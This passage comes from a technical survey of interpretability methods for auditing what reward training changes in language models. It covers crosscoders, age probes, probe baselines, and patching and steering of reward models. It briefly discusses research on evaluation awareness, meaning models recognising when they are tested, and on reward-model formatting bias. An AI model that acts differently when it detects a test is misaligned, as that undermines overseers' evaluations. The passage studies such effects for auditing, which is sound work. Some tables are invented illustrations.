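A feature that both models share reduces the reconstruction error for both, while a feature found only in the trained policy reduces it for that model alone. Because only a limited number of features can be active on each token, the crosscoder tends to use them for what the models have in common. Kassem and colleagues argue that this is especially harmful after narrow training, which may produce small changes that appear on few texts. A change that affects only answers to children would therefore be easy to miss, particularly if the crosscoder's training text contains few prompts from children.

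Some crosscoders make the opposite mistake and report an old feature as new. This can happen when they enforce sparsity with a penalty on each feature's strength times its decoder lengths, instead of with BatchTopK. Suppose a direction has strength $s$ in one model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $t$. Training minimises

$$(s - t)^2 + \lambda t,$$

so the best $t$ is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Let $\lambda = 2$, and let the direction have strength 0.9 in the original policy and 3.0 in the trained one. The true ratio is 0.77, but the crosscoder reconstructs strengths of 0 and 2.0 and reports a ratio of 1. An amplified feature now looks entirely new.

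*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) attributes false differences to this shrinkage and to crosscoders splitting one shared concept into separate features for each model. It compares the penalty with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and most later studies have adopted BatchTopK. Real differences can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things and to be active on a lot of text.

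### Reserving room for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary of their dedicated-feature crosscoder in advance, so that some features can reconstruct only model A, some only model B, and the rest both. The exclusive features get no training signal from the other model, so training does not push them to become shared.

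Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new crosscoder design on simulated activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, some of them shared concepts it had labelled exclusive. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, because further tests can rule out false positives but can't recover features the crosscoder missed.

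They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Qwen's exclusive features included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Communist Party feature. The results depended partly on chance, since in three training runs with different random seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time but the American one only twice. Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Anthropic warns that a single comparison can turn up thousands of them.

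Jiralerspong and Bricken also point out that a feature exclusive to one model is an exclusive representation, not necessarily exclusive knowledge, so Llama may still know the Communist Party's positions. Likewise, a child-safety feature found only in the trained policy would not show that the policy knew nothing about child safety before training. The design forces every dedicated feature's ratio to be 0 or 1, so the ratio is not evidence that the feature is new. In preliminary experiments, the method sometimes worked poorly when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison an audit of reward training needs.

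Delta-Crosscoder, by Kassem and colleagues, is designed for that comparison. It adds a term to the training objective that penalises errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{\text{post}} - h^{\text{pre}}) - (W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{post}} - W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{pre}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $z_\Delta$ is the part of the code for the 80% of features not reserved as shared. The shared features cannot contribute to this prediction, so they can't absorb the change. Kassem and colleagues also have both models answer ordinary prompts, then run each model on its own answers and on the other's. The two sets of answers differ in whatever way training changed them, which makes the differences in activations easier to detect.

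The test used ten models that had each acquired a narrow habit or belief through fine-tuning, such as giving risky financial advice or believing a false fact about baking. A method succeeded if adding or subtracting one of its features changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated the feature made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and an earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six. Kassem and colleagues count four successes for each of two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, but they list five for one of them. They don't describe any of the ten models as trained against a reward, so Delta-Crosscoder's performance on reward-trained policies is still unknown.

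A further test compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared features had ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, and none changed the model's behaviour consistently. An auditor should run this test too, because it shows how far the ratio differs from 0.5 when training has changed nothing.

### What earlier studies found after reward training

Reward training appears to create fewer new features than training on example answers. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems. They trained one version to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and the other using GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers. Imitation badly damaged some other abilities. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a commonsense test fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after imitation,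 but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

Shi and colleagues then trained crosscoders on the middle layer. Most features had ratios near 0.5 after both imitation and reinforcement learning, but imitation produced many above 0.8 and some close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced few extreme ones. The pattern also held for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The training settings may explain part of the difference, because imitation used a learning rate fifty times higher. The crosscoders also used a sparsity penalty that can make amplified features look new.

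They also trained a single crosscoder on the original model and both trained versions. It had a third decoder and a score for each model's share of the total decoder length. This method would suit PARED, whose best policies imitated demonstrations before training on the reward. It might confirm that imitation introduced the opening sentence that both trained policies used in the weapons conversation, and show whether the reward then strengthened that tendency.

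Shi and colleagues tracked how the features changed over time by training a separate crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and comparing the 50 most model-specific features. The lists overlapped substantially during imitation but hardly at all between neighbouring checkpoints during reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model's features. But they note that independently trained crosscoders may learn entirely different features, so low overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) avoids this problem by fitting one crosscoder to many snapshots of a model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then fine-tune its dictionary to see how the features change.

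Finally, Shi and colleagues looked for features behind the improvement on other subjects. They took questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and kept features that were more active in the trained model on all five test sets. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. Switching them off in the trained models made between 14% and 46% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model and test. Turning them up in the original models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the wrong ones.

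Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models had the necessary knowledge but didn't naturally use it. That may be right, but the effects look larger because they chose only questions the original model had answered wrongly, so changing its answers could only raise the score. On a test with four options per question, choosing again at random would correct about a quarter of the errors. On OpenBookQA, which has four options, turning up the features corrected 36% for the smaller model and 12.5% for the larger. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect depends on these particular ones.

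The training algorithm matters as well. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six algorithms on versions of one preference dataset. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods, while the other four learn directly from labelled answers. A probe on each model's best layer then tried to tell preferred answers from rejected ones:

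| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

The preference was easier to read with a probe after GRPO and KTO, but harder in two of the three models after DPO and ORPO. KTO's probe used a different version of the dataset, which may explain some of its lead. A weaker probe result doesn't imply worse answers. On a general test of conversation, Llama scored 6.45 out of 10 after DPO, slightly above its original 6.33, but only 2.12 after ORPO. An audience preference might also become harder to read inside a policy that has learned to follow it.

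Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders to classify features as preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected by training, or as exclusive to one model. They conclude that DPO mostly redirected features and ORPO weakened them. The evidence for this classification is weak, however. Between 94% and 97% of the dictionary features were never active by the end of training. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the cutoff for calling a feature exclusive to the trained model was a ratio of 0.5. Kassem and colleagues got ratios of up to 0.506 from two identical models, so this cutoff could label many unchanged features as new. Sinha and colleagues also ran no causal tests, which they acknowledge.

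### A before-and-after test for audiences

None of these studies varied the audience, and no published study appears to have run the test proposed below, which compares child and adult prompts both before and after training. A before-and-after comparison alone would mix what the policy learned about children with everything else it learned. A comparison of child and adult prompts in the trained policy alone would include whatever the original model had already learned about children.

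The auditor gives both copies of the policy the same questions, once labelled for a child and once for an adult, and records the feature activations at the last token before the answer. Activations recorded during the answer would differ simply because the two copies would write different texts. To study features that become active only during an answer, the auditor can feed both copies the same prewritten answers under both labels.

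Let $z_i^m(x,a)$ be the strength of feature $i$ when the crosscoder encodes only model $m$'s activation, for question $x$ and audience $a$. The feature's audience gap in that model is

$$G_i^m = \lVert d_i^m \rVert \cdot \operatorname{mean}_x\big[z_i^m(x,\text{child}) - z_i^m(x,\text{adult})\big],$$

and the quantity of interest is the change, $G_i^{\text{post}} - G_i^{\text{pre}}$. The decoder length is included because a crosscoder can represent amplification by lengthening $d_i^{\text{post}}$ while $z_i$ stays the same. If training makes a feature stronger by the same amount for both audiences, the change in its gap is zero.

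The auditor has to encode the models separately because a standard crosscoder gives both the same $z$. Shi and colleagues compared their models this way. The method works only if each encoder works without the other, so the auditor should first check that each model's own code reconstructs its activations well. The crosscoder's training text should also contain many prompts with both labels.

Some gaps could grow even if the reward treated all audiences the same. For example, a model that already used slightly shorter sentences for children before training might increase that difference under any reward that favours clear writing. Two control runs would help separate this effect from what the audience-conditioned reward taught. Both start from the same copy of the policy, use the same prompts and train for the same number of steps.

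In the shuffled-label run, the developer randomly reassigns the child and adult labels in the reward's training data, then fits a reward for each label and trains the policy as usual. The two rewards then differ only by chance. In the pooled run, the developer uses one reward for both audiences, but the policy's prompt still names the audience. If gaps grow in the shuffled run but not in the pooled one, the policy has probably learned accidental differences between the two shuffled rewards.

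These invented audience gaps show how to read the results:

| Feature | Before training | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User is a child | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short sentences | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "Ask a grown-up" | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The gap for short sentences grows by 0.5, but it grows about as much in the controls, so the audience-conditioned reward probably didn't cause the increase. The gap for refusal grows by 0.7 with real labels and by at most 0.1 in the controls. This is good evidence that the difference between the child and adult rewards changed the policy.

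With thousands of features, some gaps will grow by chance. If training has no real effect on any of a dictionary's 20,000 features, about 200 will still pass a test at the 1% level. The auditor should therefore choose features on half of the questions, measure them on the other half, and repeat each kind of run with several random seeds. A real effect should exceed the largest changes in the control runs.

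All the policies should share one crosscoder, since features from separate crosscoders may not match. However, a feature found in only one of four policies reduces only one of four reconstruction errors, so it is even easier to miss. Adding Delta-Crosscoder's difference term for each trained policy might help, but nobody seems to have tried it with more than two models.

For PARED, the "before" copy should be the policy after it was trained to imitate the demonstrations. Those demonstrations differ by audience, so a comparison with the original Qwen model would wrongly attribute the effects of imitation to the reward. Comparing the policy before and after training with the reward could also help show whether it learned to associate PARED's code "Population: B" with children. If it did, the code should start to activate the feature that is active for "the user is eight years old", as well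 as the refusal features.

### New, amplified and newly connected features

A crosscoder is best at finding new features, such as "ask a grown-up" in the table, especially if it reserves capacity for differences. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that reward training may produce few new features. A crosscoder can also detect an amplified feature, through a ratio above 0.5 or a wider audience gap, provided that the sparsity method doesn't shrink the original direction to zero.

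Training can also change how later layers use a feature without changing the feature itself. In the table, "user is a child" has the same gap in every run, but later layers may have learned to produce a refusal in response to it. A crosscoder at that feature's layer would give it a ratio of 0.5 and would not detect this change.

A crosscoder at a later layer might detect the result but could represent it misleadingly. Suppose both policies refuse to help build a weapon, but only the trained one refuses a child's question about bleach. The two models share one code, so the crosscoder can't turn the refusal feature on for one and off for the other. To reconstruct both activations, it may add a second refusal feature that belongs only to the trained policy. An auditor who compared the two features' directions would find them nearly parallel, which suggests that an old feature has become active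 in a new situation.

To find the connection itself, the auditor has to change the child feature in both copies and compare the answers. If turning it up makes only the trained policy refuse, the connection is probably new. If the original policy refuses too, the connection was already there. Kassem and colleagues found something similar to the second case with the baking model. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with the claim when they added the direction that Delta-Crosscoder had found. The original model could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning made it respond that way normally.

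## Whether the model encodes the audience or the prompt gives it away

An auditor has to find a child feature in the policy before they can change it and see how the answers change. The usual tool is a probe trained to predict the audience from the model's activations. Probes for a user's age have reached 98% accuracy, but so has a classifier that only counts words and letters in the conversation. A probe's accuracy therefore means little until the auditor knows how much of it the prompt alone explains.

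### How a probe reads an audience

The auditor collects prompts from known audiences, runs the model on each one, and records the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token. A logistic regression then learns weights $\theta$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$P(\text{child} \mid h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b)$$

is high for children's prompts and low for the others. The probe's accuracy is the share of held-out prompts that it classifies correctly. High accuracy shows that a flat boundary in the space of activations separates the audiences. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or even that the model did more than carry a word such as "child" forward from the prompt.

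Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes of this kind on Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. The age groups were under 13, 13–17, 18–64 and over 64. They added the start of a reply to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained "reading" probes on the activation at the last token of this addition. They also trained "control" probes, meant for changing the model's behaviour, on the activation at the end of the user's message. The best reading probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

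Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, but accuracy would rise with depth even if the network only copied words that hint at who the user is. The added sentence ends with the same word in every conversation, so its last token carries no information about the user until attention brings it there from earlier tokens.

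They also tested the probes on 19 people. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for every participant would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all of them were adults with degrees and 11 of the 19 were women.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. Let $T$ be the property that the probe predicts, $O$ a simple description of the input, such as its word counts, and $I$ the full input. For any information $S$, the best achievable score is the share of $T$'s variance that an ideal prediction from $S$ accounts for:

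$$\rho_S^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[T \mid S]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)} .$$

The floor is $\rho_O^2$, the best score from the simple description, and the ceiling is $\rho_I^2$, the best score from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom. If the probe scores $R_H^2$, the fraction of the headroom that it recovers is

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2} .$$

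For categories such as age groups, Garg uses accuracy instead of $R^2$. The headroom can vanish because the simple description already reveals the answer, which raises the floor, or because even the full input doesn't contain the answer, which lowers the ceiling. A prompt containing "I am eight" has the first problem, and "What is 7 × 8?" has the second, since a child or an adult could have typed it.

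Garg applied this to Chen and colleagues' published conversations. The floor came from a classifier that used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character sequences, with no language model.

| Attribute | Most common group | Floor | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
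| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's 95% interval, and every control probe falls below the floor. $U_H$ is unstable because the floor is so close to the ceiling. Taking the ceiling as 1, as Garg does, the rounded figures for gender give $(0.94 - 0.92)/(1 - 0.92) = 0.25$. But the interval for the gender floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so $U_H$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45. Garg therefore relies on comparing the accuracies directly.

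The classifier did about as well with the user's messages alone, so the cues were in what the imaginary users wrote. Some of these cues came from the style of the model that wrote the users' messages. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age and 0.76 for gender. Testing the probes on the same split would be fairer, but nobody has published their accuracy on it.

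Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish whether the model represents its user. The conversations were meant to reveal the attribute, so a probe can do almost no better than a classifier that sees only the text. In other cases, probes clearly beat the text classifier. For example, probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, reached 0.97, while the word-based classifier was at chance.

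A probe can also fall below the floor because the network has discarded some of the wording, even if it has added something new. Garg therefore also trains a probe on the simple description and the activations together, and measures how much the activations add.

### When the label is in the prompt

PARED's policy is an extreme case, because its prompts for adults and children differ only in the letter A or B. Wiliński and colleagues included every question in their demonstration data once for each audience, so a question's topic and style give no clue to the label. The letter alone identifies the audience, so the floor is exactly 1. This leaves zero headroom, so the formula for $U_H$ divides by zero.

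A probe for this label should reach nearly 100% accuracy on the trained policy, the original Qwen model, a policy trained with shuffled labels, and a policy whose reward ignored the audience, because all four receive the same letter in their prompts. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the reward from the probe's high accuracy.

A more useful target would be something the label doesn't determine, such as the size of the audience interaction for each question. This should be large for the bleach question and close to zero for "What is 7 × 8?" The auditor would calculate it from the reward, using fixed pairs of answers, and train a probe to predict it from the policy's activations just before the answer. The baseline would be a classifier given only the words of the question. If the probe beat this baseline by more after the policy's training than before, the policy would have gained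 some information about where the reward treats the audiences differently. No published study appears to have tried this.

### Paraphrased labels

An auditor can lower the floor by training a probe on one wording of the label and testing it on another. A word-based classifier trained on "the user is a child" can use little of what it learned when the test prompt says "the user is in Year 4". The auditor has to measure the floor with the same split, since phrases such as "years old" may appear in both sets.

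*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much the wording can matter. It studies evaluation awareness, which is whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and kept the task identical. For each of the 36 pairs of wordings, Noël subtracted the average activation for ordinary use from the average for a test, which gave each model 36 directions for the same concept. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means they point exactly the same way, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37.

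The choice of wording could even reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and score was +0.94 with one description of ordinary use and −0.82 with another. Adding more wordings would make such comparisons much more reliable, while adding more tasks would barely help. Noël recommends using many wordings, combining every version of one condition with every version of the other, and scoring a direction unrelated to the concept as a control. An audience audit could combine six descriptions of a child with six of an adult and hold out some of each for testing. Simpler controls are also worth running. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with random directions and with classifiers given only the prompt's length or special tokens.

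The auditor could also use a probe to check whether PARED's training connected B with children. The auditor would train the probe to tell A from B, test it on plain descriptions such as "the user is eight" and "the user is forty", and see whether it succeeds in the trained policy but not in the original model. Such success could also come from a direction for caution unrelated to age. Testing the probe on a description of an adult who needs careful advice, such as someone with a heart condition, would help distinguish the two explanations.

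### Audiences that the conversation only implies

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that the users in Chen and colleagues' conversations reveal their group mostly through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes on the model. They trained their own probes on short introductions that either stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old…") or, for a separate "no information" class, stated none. The probes reached 100% accuracy on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. A word-based classifier could presumably match that accuracy on these introductions, but the probes become informative when applied to conversations that never state the attribute.

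In these conversations, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some neutral and some stereotypically linked to a group. After six rounds with items linked to Asian people, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. The figures for Llama were 24.6% and zero. Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for a probe, because the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when asked.

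In neutral conversations, which gave no clue to the user's age, the age probes for Gemma and Llama still drifted towards "child" over time. An auditor who tested only conversations about cartoons and school would have mistaken this drift for evidence that the model had detected a child.

Implied audiences are much harder to identify in real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on conversations whose users had reported their own age, gender and other attributes. The best probes scored about 40 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With only two groups of equal size, where guessing would score about 50, they reached about 70. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, was given the conversation and asked about the user. On age, it did slightly worse than always naming the most common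 group.

Models also respond differently to stated and implied audiences. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the user's age, gender or ethnicity through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation. They then compared the models' answers across groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. Stating the group in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of the 24, real earlier conversations in 9, and names in the system prompt in 1. Another cue produced the same differences as the real conversations in only two of those 9. Weeber and colleagues conclude that the models don't seem to connect a user's conversation, or even their name, with an explicit description of the same group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes a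 similar comparison and includes dialect.

A policy trained with the label "child" might therefore treat a child as an adult when the label is missing. PARED's training used the same questions under both labels, so a childish way of writing never predicted which reward would apply.

### When topic passes for audience

Children and adults ask about different things, so a model can seem to respond to a user's age when it is responding to the topic. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tests this for groups of adults. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of real conversations on other subjects, and had three models answer. Where the difference was significant, the average salaries recommended to the two most different groups were typically only $342 apart, although recommendations in individual conversations could differ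 by up to $20,000.

To find out what drove the larger differences, they fitted regressions on the user's attributes, the conversation's topic and many measures of its language. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Earlier talk of luxury travel raised Llama's recommended salary, and talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it. Younger users discuss job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations.

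A direct comparison shows the average gap between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users:

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to the gap, while changing the group adds $4 to $25. But including topic in the regressions reduced the influence of the users' attributes by only about 15%, so topic doesn't explain all the differences between groups.

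The same thing could happen with an audience-conditioned reward if the children's training questions were about dinosaurs and homework, and the adults' were about mortgages. The policy could earn most of the reward by giving simple answers about dinosaurs to everyone, and a probe trained on the same questions could reach high accuracy by recognising the topic. Asking every question under both labels, as Wiliński and colleagues did, prevents this when the audience is stated. When the audience is implied, the auditor needs questions from children and adults about the same topics. Questions from parents on behalf of a child are another good test, because the question is about a child but the reader is an adult.

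When no single floor is obviously right, Garg suggests reporting several, each using more information than the last. Here, the first could use only the topic, the second could add the length of the message, and the third could use all its words. A probe that beats the first floor but not the third uses information in the wording beyond the topic, but that information is available without the model.

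### Labels that conflict with the writing

If children's prompts always carry both a child label and childish writing, a probe can't show which of them the model responds to. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found a similar problem in a probe trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The probe had learned to detect the benchmark format rather than evaluation itself. When another model rewrote the chat requests as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation.

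Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and the error fell to 7.2%. Devbunova claims only that the usual training data can't isolate a representation of being tested, not that models lack one. Even the better probe may have detected where the prompts came from rather than their purpose, since both kinds of ordinary request came from one collection of chats and the evaluation prompts came from other collections.

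*Reading Between the Prompts* tested conversations in which users introduced themselves as members of one group and then mentioned things stereotypically linked to another. Llama's probe mostly predicted the stated identity, but it still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's probe often predicted the stereotyped group instead. It did so in 56% to 74% of conversations with white users, non-binary users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, and it predicted the stated group in 24% to 39%.

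Writing style can also outweigh a stated cue. *It's How You Ask* (2026) combines gender-associated writing styles with male and female names at the end of the message. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Only the style affected the answers. The probes used activations averaged over the whole prompt, which may have weakened the name's signal, but the averaging doesn't explain why the name had no effect on the answers.

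For an audience audit, a child and an adult could each write the bleach question in their own words, and each version would appear with both labels. If the probe is trained on unlabelled writing, testing it on prompts where the label and the writing conflict would show which one it follows. The audit could also check the policy's answers to these prompts. PARED's reward depends on the label, so a policy that has learned it should give the short answer to anyone labelled a child, however they write.

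### Held-out audiences

The auditor can also leave a whole audience out of the probe's training data. They could train a probe on descriptions of children aged 7 to 9 and adults aged 30 to 50, then test it on descriptions of five-year-olds and pensioners. If the model represents age as a scale, the probe's score for a 14-year-old should fall between its scores for the two training groups. A word-based classifier trained on the same groups again serves as the baseline.

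This floor can fall below chance because a cue may reverse its meaning in the new group. Garg found an extreme case in which a classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another misclassified every statement that one number is smaller. Short sentences might point to a child in the training data but to an adult learning English in the test data. In such cases, Garg compares the accuracies directly with the floor and with chance instead of calculating $U_H$.

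The auditor should run the same test on the policy from before the reward training, since it may already have represented five-year-olds and pensioners.

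## Testing whether a feature is used and whether it is real

To find out whether a policy or reward model uses an audience feature, the auditor has to change the feature while the model runs and measure how the answer or score changes. The auditor also has to check the sparse autoencoder that supplied the feature, because an autoencoder can miss features, merge them, or learn different ones from one training run to the next.

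### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation switches a feature off by subtracting its contribution from the activation:

$$h' = h - z_i d_i .$$

The prompt, the weights and the rest of that activation stay the same, and the later layers use $h'$. If the child feature is responsible for the short bleach answer, the policy should be less likely to give that answer. Ablation can understate a feature's role, because later layers may recover the same information from the word "child", which is still in the prompt. It can also overstate the feature's role, since removing a large part of any activation may make the model worse at everything.

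Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, for instance to make the policy treat an adult's prompt as a child's. This shows what the direction can do, but the auditor picks $\alpha$, so the effect may come from pushing the activation further than any real prompt would.

Activation patching avoids that problem by copying a value from another run. The auditor runs the bleach question with each label and gives the adult run the child run's value:

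$$h'_{\text{adult}} = h_{\text{adult}} + \big(z_i^{\text{child}} - z_i^{\text{adult}}\big)\, d_i .$$

Researchers often patch a whole layer instead of one feature, which carries over everything else that differs between the runs. If the two texts have different lengths, patching can also copy activations to the wrong words. Replacing a one-token label with another one-token label keeps the positions matched.

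The result of a patch can also depend on its direction. Suppose the policy gives the short answer when a prompt contains either a child label or childish spelling. If a prompt contains both, removing one changes nothing, even though the policy uses both cues, but adding one to an adult's prompt has the full effect. If the policy instead requires both cues together, removing one has the full effect and adding one to an adult's prompt changes nothing. An auditor should therefore patch from child to adult and from adult to child.

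Whatever the method, the quantity to measure is the difference between audiences. In this invented example, the short answer's lead is its log-odds over the full answer in the policy's output.

| Intervention | Lead for the child | Lead for the adult | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ablate feature A | +0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Ablate feature B | +0.5 | −2.5 | 3.0 |

Ablating feature A or feature B makes the short answer less likely for the child by the same amount. Only feature A carries part of the audience distinction, because feature B makes short answers more likely for everybody. An auditor who tested only the child's prompt could not tell the two features apart.

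### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Attribution, which multiplies each component's contribution by the reward direction, takes much less compute than intervention. Nadaf compared the two methods on the Skywork and ArmoRM reward models. Each model has 32 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, which gives 64 components per model. For each component, Nadaf computed the attribution, then patched the component by replacing its activations on the preferred answer with those from the rejected one, and recorded how far the score moved. If attribution were a good substitute for patching, the two methods would rank the components in the same order.

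They didn't. These are the rank correlations between the sizes of the two effects:

| Kind of comparison | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The evidence is limited because each correlation in the table comes from a single pair of answers, with three pairs per model. Nadaf ran the attributions on about 695 pairs per model, but probably used so few for the correlations because patching is slow. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution, so covering 695 pairs would have taken two weeks of GPU time per model. The results also depend on the statistic. ArmoRM's correlation for correctness rises from +0.125 to +0.42 when it is calculated from the effects themselves instead of their ranks.

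On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward layers had the three largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two feed-forward layers, at 30.31 and 11.53 points. Nadaf explains this by redundancy, saying that other paths compensate for a late layer but nothing can repair damage to an early one.

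Compensation by later layers can't be the full explanation, because only a rescaling step and the reward head come after the last feed-forward layer. That layer may have added about the same number of points to both answers, in which case swapping its activations would change little. Or the answers may have had different lengths, so the swap missed the token that the reward head reads. The 30-point effect also looks odd, because Skywork's average lead on helpfulness pairs was only 6.4 points. A patch that moves the score that far has probably put the network into a state that neither answer would produce. Nadaf's library checks for this by flagging patched activations that lie far from normal ones.

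For an audience audit, the experiment gives a reason not to treat attribution as cause. We can't use it to estimate how often the audience-interaction score from the earlier section on reward models would mislead, because Nadaf tested whole layer components, not sparse features, and never varied the audience. The risk should be smallest for features at the last layer.

Steering can also repeat an attribution without adding much evidence. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging, and added each to Skywork's activations at six strengths. The reward changed almost linearly with strength. Adding the agreement direction raised it by about 1.0 point per unit, and confidence and hedging both raised it too, although they are near opposites. But for all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept direction and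 the reward direction. This pattern would follow from arithmetic alone if Nadaf added the directions near the last layer, because adding $\alpha v$ there changes $w_r^\top h$ by $\alpha\, w_r^\top v$ whatever $v$ means.

### Suppressing features to change a reward

*SteerRM* provides better evidence that sparse features can control a reward, though it studies a bias toward formatting, which is easier to isolate than the effect of an audience. Many reward models prefer answers with headings, bullet points and bold type. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in two versions, identical except for the Markdown formatting. They ranked the sparse features by how much more active each was on the formatted version, divided by how much that difference varied, and set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

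They tested this on six reward models built on Llama 3.1, using a benchmark with three kinds of comparison. In the hard ones, the wrong answer has the better formatting. In the easy ones, the right answer does, and in the normal ones, both answers have the same formatting.

| Average over six reward models | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | +7.3 |
| Normal | 74.1% | 73.1% | −1.0 |
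| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | −5.1 |

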